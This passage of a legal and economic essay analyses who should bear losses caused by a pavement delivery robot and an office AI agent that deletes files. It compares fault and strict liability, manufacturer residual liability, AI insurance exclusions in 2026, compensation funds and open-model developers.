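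A legislator who copied those rules word for word would therefore leave out many victims of office agents. But covering all financial loss could make an operator liable to dozens of firms for one deleted drawing that delays a building site. The European Parliament's draft limited this liability by covering only certain financial losses and capping compensation. This difference matters for deciding which losses to include, but it is not a reason to prefer one view of supervision over another.

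### The delivery robot and the office agent

Lior and Tilley would both award damages to the pedestrian who broke her hip. Lior would hold the robot's principal liable, most likely the delivery firm. If the court compared the robot with a human courier, the pedestrian would probably still win, because a courier should look before swerving round a bin. Tilley would apply strict liability because the robot steers itself and the supervisor could not have reacted in half a second.

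Under Rachum-Twaig's proposal, the camera feed and the stop button would partly meet the conditions. The delivery firm might still fail the monitoring condition if it relied on a person watching the feed and had no automatic alarm. The court would then presume negligence. If the firm and the manufacturer had met all the conditions, the pedestrian would have to prove some other carelessness, such as the firm letting its robots travel too fast, and she could not sue the manufacturer under product liability.

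Wagner would have the injured woman claim against the manufacturer, which works fairly well for her if she can show that the robot was defective. Mayrhofer might also make the delivery firm prove that it took proper care, because it is a professional operator that could set the robot's speed and stop it. If the manufacturer was liable but bankrupt, the firm might have to pay in its place.

In the case of the deleted drawings, Lior would hold the architects liable if they were the agent's principal, though the developer could also be a principal. The engineers would still have to persuade the court to award compensation for the lost files. If the employee who approved the deletion could see whose folders were on the list and had time to refuse, Tilley would treat the agent as assisting her, and the engineers would have to prove negligence. If she could only click to approve, Tilley would treat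 the agent as having replaced her, and the architects would be strictly liable.

The architects might do best under Rachum-Twaig's proposal. They log every action and can stop the agent, and the developer patches it, so they may need to add only an alarm for unusual behaviour to meet all the conditions. The engineers could still win by proving that the agent had access to folders it did not need.

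The case for holding the developer mainly liable is weakest here, because the engineers' company cannot claim under the EU directive. Unless national law gives it another claim against the developer, the company has to rely on a negligence claim against the architects. Mayrhofer's exception for operators with real control would then matter a great deal, because the architects chose the permissions and could have checked each deletion beforehand.

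## Who bears the loss that reasonable oversight would not have prevented

When a court excuses the operator of an autonomous system, someone else bears the loss. For example, if a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's hip, a court may excuse the firm because it supervised the robot properly. The pedestrian then bears the cost herself, unless the law moves it to the robot's maker, an insurer or a public fund.

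More oversight could prevent some of this residual loss, because a firm could nearly always hire another supervisor. Economists treat a precaution as reasonable only if it prevents more harm than it costs, so the residual loss includes accidents that would have been too expensive to prevent. It does not include harm caused by carelessness, which the careless party normally pays for.

### The delivery robot's monthly costs

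Suppose the firm can assign zero, one or two supervisors to the robot. The figures, in hundreds of euros a month, are invented. Expected harm is the average cost of accidents.

| Supervisors | Wages | Expected harm | Total cost | Firm's cost under fault liability | Firm's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One | 30 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Two | 60 | 25 | 85 | 60 | 85 |

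One supervisor is best, because a second would cost another 30 and prevent only 15 of harm. Reasonable care therefore means employing one supervisor, which leaves a loss of 40. Pedestrians bear that loss under fault liability, because the firm owes no damages once it employs her, while the firm pays it under strict liability. Employing one supervisor is the firm's cheapest choice under both rules.

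The economist Steven Shavell showed in general form, in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), that both rules give people who endanger strangers a reason to take proper care, but that they differ in how much of the dangerous activity takes place.

Suppose the robot earns the firm 50 a month before these costs. Under fault liability the firm pays its supervisor 30, keeps 20 and runs the robot. But pedestrians lose 40, so the robot's total cost is 70, which is more than it earns. Under strict liability the firm would lose 20 a month and would not run the robot. A robot that earns 80 is worth running, and the firm would run it under either rule.

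A court could in theory correct this by asking whether the robot should have been out at all, but negligence cases are mostly about how somebody did something, and seldom about whether it was worth doing. Shavell's example is a careful driver who goes out on a whim. He has no reason to consider the small risk to pedestrians, since he will not have to pay for any harm he does them.

Competition passes the same error on to customers. If the robot makes 1,000 deliveries a month, supervision and accidents cost €7 per delivery, but under fault liability the firm needs to charge only €3 to cover its share. Customers then order too many deliveries. The problem is smaller when the victims are the customers. Shavell points out that diners who know the risk of food poisoning count it as part of the price of a meal, so they eat out the right amount even if a careful restaurant is not liable. The pedestrian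 buys nothing from the delivery firm, so the risk to the pedestrian does not reduce orders.

One weakness of strict liability is that pedestrians who know they will be fully compensated have less reason to avoid streets full of robots. Shavell proved that no rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentive to limit their activity, because that would require each to bear the whole loss. He later proposed that the owners or makers of self-driving cars pay damages to the state. This avoids the problem, but it leaves victims uncompensated and gives them little reason to sue. For pavement robots, limiting the robots seems more important than limiting walking.

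Shavell's 1980 analysis leaves out the cost of running the legal system, people's dislike of risk and the question of who can afford the loss, all of which matter to an injured pedestrian. The analysis also gives no reason to exempt an activity from strict liability because it is common. Shavell criticises American courts for making that exemption in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018). In the example, a thousand ordinary robots would impose a thousand times as much residual loss on pedestrians as a single unusual one.

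### When supervision prevents less than half the harm

Shavell also sets aside limits on liability that concern causation, and under these limits the two rules can produce different levels of care. Suppose one supervisor still costs 30 but cuts the expected harm only from 100 to 60. She is worth hiring because the total cost falls from 100 to 90, but she would have prevented only 40 per cent of the accidents.

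Under fault liability, a firm with no supervisor could then win on causation every time in an English court, and it would save the 30 that a supervisor costs. Under strict liability, it would hire the supervisor. This version may be more realistic for office agents, given how many dangerous acts human reviewers miss.

### Leaving the loss with the victim

Mayrhofer would leave part of the residual loss with the victim. She calls this part the *Technisierungsrisiko*, or risk of mechanisation. It is the risk that a system with no defect and no special danger causes harm that its user could not have foreseen or avoided, and that a person, an animal or a different system would not have caused. She considers it one of the general risks of life.

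Replacing couriers with robots, like using software to look for tumours, spares some people and hurts others. If a careless courier had hurt them, the injured might have had a claim against the courier's employer, but they have none against a careful robot operator. Mayrhofer accepts this unequal treatment, arguing that nobody has a right to keep the old distribution of risks.

Her worry that strict liability would discourage safer machines is justified if the law applies strict liability only to machines. Suppose a careful human courier costs the firm as much as the supervised robot but leaves a residual loss of 50 instead of 40. If the firm must pay for the robot's residual loss but not the courier's, it saves 40 by using the courier, and pedestrians suffer 10 more in harm. A legislator could avoid this by making the firm strictly liable for both, though that would be a much larger reform.

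Her argument is weaker when the machine replaces nobody. If the architects never paid anyone to clear out old folders, their agent has not prevented any human mistakes and has only added a new way for the engineers to lose their drawings.

Victims are usually the least able to deal with the loss. The pedestrian cannot negotiate with the firm or its supplier, and she cannot make the robot safer. Health insurance may pay for her treatment but not for all her lost earnings. The engineers could at least have kept a backup, but a rule that reduces their damages if they carelessly failed to keep one already gives them a reason to do so.

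Mayrhofer makes two concessions to victims. She would hold makers strictly liable for systems whose risks are unusually serious but not serious enough to justify a ban. If the remaining losses caused intolerable hardship, the state could compensate victims afterwards, so that the public shared the cost of technology that benefits it. Germany did this for people harmed by thalidomide and for people infected with HIV through blood products, with contributions from the companies involved. But those were national scandals with many victims, and it is hard to imagine a parliament setting up a fund for one person with a broken hip.

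### Making the operator pay

Strict liability gives the operator a reason to take precautions that a court could never check. For example, a supervisor can look at the screen without paying attention, and no log will show this. An operator who is liable only for carelessness just has to show that the supervisor was at her desk, and so has less reason to keep her alert than an operator who must pay for every accident.

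Making the operator pay for the residual loss also gives him a reason to buy a safer robot. Suppose the maker can cut that loss from 40 to 20 by spending 15 a month on research and updates. An operator who has to pay for the loss would accept a price increase of up to 20, so both gain from any increase between 15 and 20. An operator with a supervision defence would pay nothing extra, because he does not bear the loss.

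The bargain depends on the operator being able to recognise a safer robot, and often he cannot, because design faults may appear only after months of use. A large delivery company could demand test results or a promise from the maker to reimburse it for damages, but a small architecture practice usually has to accept the developer's standard terms.

Bargaining is also harder when neither side knows who would have to pay without a contract, and the American precedents that Eastland found are too few to make that clear.

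The main difficulty with making operators pay is that some have too little money. Suppose each accident costs 1,000, or €100,000. The expected harm of 100 then means a 10 per cent chance of an accident each month, which one supervisor cuts to 4 per cent. A firm with assets of only 400 can lose no more than 400.

Under strict liability, this firm expects to pay 40 a month without a supervisor and 46 with one (30 in wages and 16 in damages), so it does not hire one. Under fault liability, it expects to pay 40 without a supervisor and only the 30 in wages with one, so it hires one. In this example, firms with assets between 300 and 500 supervise better under fault liability. This is an argument for a supervision defence, though it assumes that the court will notice when the supervisor is missing. Even if the court does, the pedestrian still bears the loss when an accident happens despite the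 supervisor's presence.

Compulsory insurance would be a better answer, if operators can get it. Another would be to make someone else cover what the operator cannot pay. Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier have proposed, for example, that a manufacturer should pay when the user of a dangerous product is liable but insolvent.

### Making the maker pay

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes *manufacturer residual liability*. Under this rule, the manufacturer pays for the harm if both the operator and the victim were careful, whether or not the robot was defective. If only one of them was careless, that person bears the loss. If both were careless, the ordinary rules on shared fault apply.

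In their model, the expected harm is

(*wz* / *r*) × *p*(*x*, *y*) × *L*

Here *w* is how much the operator uses the robot, and *z* is how much the victim does the activity that exposes her to it. The operator takes care *x* and the victim takes care *y*. The probability of an accident given that care is *p*, and the loss from an accident is *L*. The maker spends *r* on research, and doubling *r* halves the expected harm. The maker should keep spending until the last euro of research prevents one euro of expected harm.

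In the delivery example, the research that costs 15 and cuts the residual loss from 40 to 20 is worthwhile because it reduces the total cost from 70 to 65. If pedestrians bear the loss, the maker has no financial reason to do it. Under the proposed rule, the maker would pay 40 in damages without the research and 35 in research and damages with it. It would therefore do the research even if customers could not tell that the new robot was safer, because the maker itself would save money, and competition would lead it to pass the saving on in its price.

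A court could hardly achieve the same result with a negligence test, because it would have to decide how much research the maker should have done, and the maker knows far more about that than a judge does.

Research can also change what counts as reasonable supervision. If it also halves the harm from an unsupervised robot, from 100 to 50, the supervisor prevents only 30 of harm and costs 30. After any further improvement, her wages would exceed the harm she prevents. Guerra and colleagues assume that this is typical, because automation replaces human care more than it adds to it. A statute that permanently required a human supervisor would then waste money.

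Under this rule, operators again run robots too much, this time at the maker's expense. A careful operator pays only his supervisor, so he will run a robot that earns 50 even though its total cost is now 65. The authors expect the maker to solve this by charging for use, for example by the kilometre. If the maker recovers its 35 through the sale price and these fees, the operator bears the full 65 and stops running that robot. He would run a robot that earns 68, which was not worth running before the research.

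They choose the maker over the operator mainly because the maker can measure how much a customer uses a robot and charge for it, whereas the operator has trouble measuring how safe the robot is and demanding improvements. Developers of hosted agents could do this easily because many already charge by use. But use is a poor measure of danger. An agent that renames photographs all night may use more computing power than one that deletes a company's database in nine seconds, so the developer would also have to charge according to the agent's permissions.

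The rule would also help the engineers if they lacked evidence, because they could recover from the developer if they failed to prove that the architects were careless. The developer would then have good reason to keep detailed logs and prove the carelessness itself. That would help victims but be worse for the employee who clicked "approve", since the developer would have the best evidence and would gain by blaming her.

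It also covers cases where a reviewer would have missed the mistake anyway. The operator pays only if his negligence was the main cause of the harm. If an attentive employee would also have approved the deletion, the developer bears the loss instead of the engineers. A developer that expects to pay in such cases has a reason to design approval prompts that people can use, and to require its customers to use them.

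Parisi stresses in *Liability or no liability?* that the maker would pay even if nothing malfunctioned, which goes well beyond product liability. Most American drafts that would place losses on developers have narrower conditions or cover only catastrophes.

No country has tried the rule, and Guerra and colleagues describe their account of its effects as theoretical. They assume competitive markets and a human operator with some control over the robot. For a fully autonomous robot, the rule would become strict liability for the maker, reduced or excluded if the victim was careless. They also treat the maker as one company. With an office agent, one firm may supply the model and another the program that runs it, and the rule does not specify how those two firms should divide the loss.

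Makers can also go bankrupt while their robots are still on the pavement. One proposal is for makers to lease their robots or set expiry dates, so that they can withdraw old ones while still in business. After a maker fails, courts could treat the use of an obsolete robot as negligence, and inspectors could take it off the road. These measures don't help a pedestrian hit by a fairly new robot whose maker failed last month. The rule also doesn't help if the operator was careless and has no money, unless the law adds something like Hay and Spier's proposal.

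### Insurance and the exclusions of 2026

An insurer differs from the other candidates because it normally pays only after the law has made its customer liable. If the delivery firm succeeds with a supervision defence, its insurer owes the pedestrian nothing either. Under strict liability, the insurer would cover a residual loss that the firm could not afford and spread it across many customers.

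Whether an insured firm still supervises its robot depends on the premium. If the insurer charges 100 for an unsupervised robot and 40 for a supervised one, the firm will hire the supervisor, as it would without insurance. If every firm pays the same premium, the firm will save the supervisor's wages by not hiring her. Insurers can inspect supervision and refuse reckless customers, but they need accident records to set the right price.

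Those records hardly exist for AI. For years, ordinary business policies covered losses from AI because they did not exclude them, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, reports that this coverage is ending in the United States. Insurers fear many identical claims at once, because spreading risk across customers does not work if they all claim together. A badly calibrated inspection system, for example, can pass thousands of defective products before anyone notices, and a fault in a widely used model could make thousands of office agents delete the wrong files in one afternoon.

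The Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, defined as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including computer code. The architects' agent almost certainly meets that definition. Whether the delivery robot does is open to dispute, especially if a language model plans its route but a separate system steers it.

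*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, counted 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. In mid-2025 there had been none. The count covers filings with state regulators, so it does not show how many policies contain an exclusion. Nearly all the records concern types of insurance that small businesses and contractors commonly buy.

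The wording can apply to very minor uses of AI. A builder who uses it for one cost estimate and does everything else by hand might lose cover for a later claim connected with that estimate. Businesses could buy separate cyber insurance when insurers excluded hacking from general policies, but Rosanes found no equivalent product for generative AI on the ordinary state-regulated market.

*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the exclusions have also reached professional liability policies. That matters more to the architects, because a general policy that covers property damage may never have covered deleted drawings. A think tank found that most insurers still do not mention AI in their policies, which leaves claims open to dispute (described in Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, chief executive of the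 insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. She told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that most companies have not bought AI-specific cover. She has a commercial interest in this view, but the filings are consistent with it.

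An operator whose insurance excludes the harm is still liable and has to pay from his own assets, which may not be enough if the operator is a small firm. A legislator who makes operators strictly liable without checking that they can buy insurance may therefore give victims a right to compensation that they cannot collect. Requiring insurance does not solve this by itself, because insurers could refuse to sell it. Strict liability might eventually create a market by making more businesses want insurance, but the first victims would be hurt before that market existed.

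### Compensation funds

A fund can pay victims without establishing who was at fault. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers such funds for harm caused by AI agents. The fund would check only that the harm happened and falls in a category it covers. An industry-funded American scheme for vaccine injuries has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s.

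The pedestrian would probably get her money sooner from a fund than from a lawsuit, and she would be paid even if the operator and the maker were insolvent. The effect on safety depends on who pays into the fund. A flat levy of 40 on every robot would discourage firms from running robots that earn too little, but it would not reward them for using a supervisor or doing better research. A maker that had cut its residual loss to 20 would pay for its competitors' accidents. If membership were voluntary, that maker would leave, and the levy on the others would have to rise.

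Haykel acknowledges this problem and adds that nobody has enough data to set the contributions. Harm from agents is also much more varied than harm from vaccines. He suggests that the government collect incident reports and start with a pilot covering one narrow kind of harm, such as payments that an AI agent makes without permission. Deleted drawings would be harder to include, because the fund would have to value them and check that the engineers had no backup.

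The most useful model he mentions is the American fund for oil spills, which compensates victims when the polluter cannot or will not pay, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A fund for agents could pay the engineers first, then recover the money from the architects if they had been careless. If developers financed the rest according to how much people used their agents and how often those agents did harm, this would be close to manufacturer residual liability, with added protection against bankruptcy.

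### Open models and small firms

Strict liability for AI companies gained support in the autumn of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, lists three objections: it might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

The objection about open models is the most serious one against any rule that makes the developer pay. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot count how often people use them or charge the usage fee that makes manufacturer residual liability work. It also cannot insist on a supervisor or repair copies that others have downloaded. A developer that earns nothing from a free model but pays for all its accidents will probably stop publishing, even if the model does far more good than harm, because the benefits go to other people.

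For most downloaded models, it would be more sensible to place the residual loss on whoever runs the copy, because that person decides how much to use it and what it can access. But she may be a student with no assets or insurance. If the model can also do serious damage, a developer that releases it to everyone leaves her victims with nobody who can compensate them. A legislator could reasonably keep the developer liable for the worst harm and make users liable for ordinary accidents.

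Small firms also object that strict liability could leave the market to large companies if insurers exclude AI. A large delivery company can absorb a €100,000 claim, while a firm with three robots might close. German farmers won their supervision defence in 1908 with a similar argument. But excusing a small firm leaves the loss with the injured pedestrian, who can usually afford it even less. If the public wants small firms to use robots that do not earn enough to cover the accidents they cause, subsidising the firms' insurance would be fairer than making the people they injure pay.

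The worry about customers' markets arises because a developer would want to control a risk that it has to pay for. A developer that is liable for harm done by every careful architect's agent might prefer to offer the filing service itself, with its own staff and limits on access. It could also restrict its agents to customers large enough to share the cost. Pedestrians and engineers might be safer, but architects would have fewer suppliers to choose from and less power to bargain over who pays.
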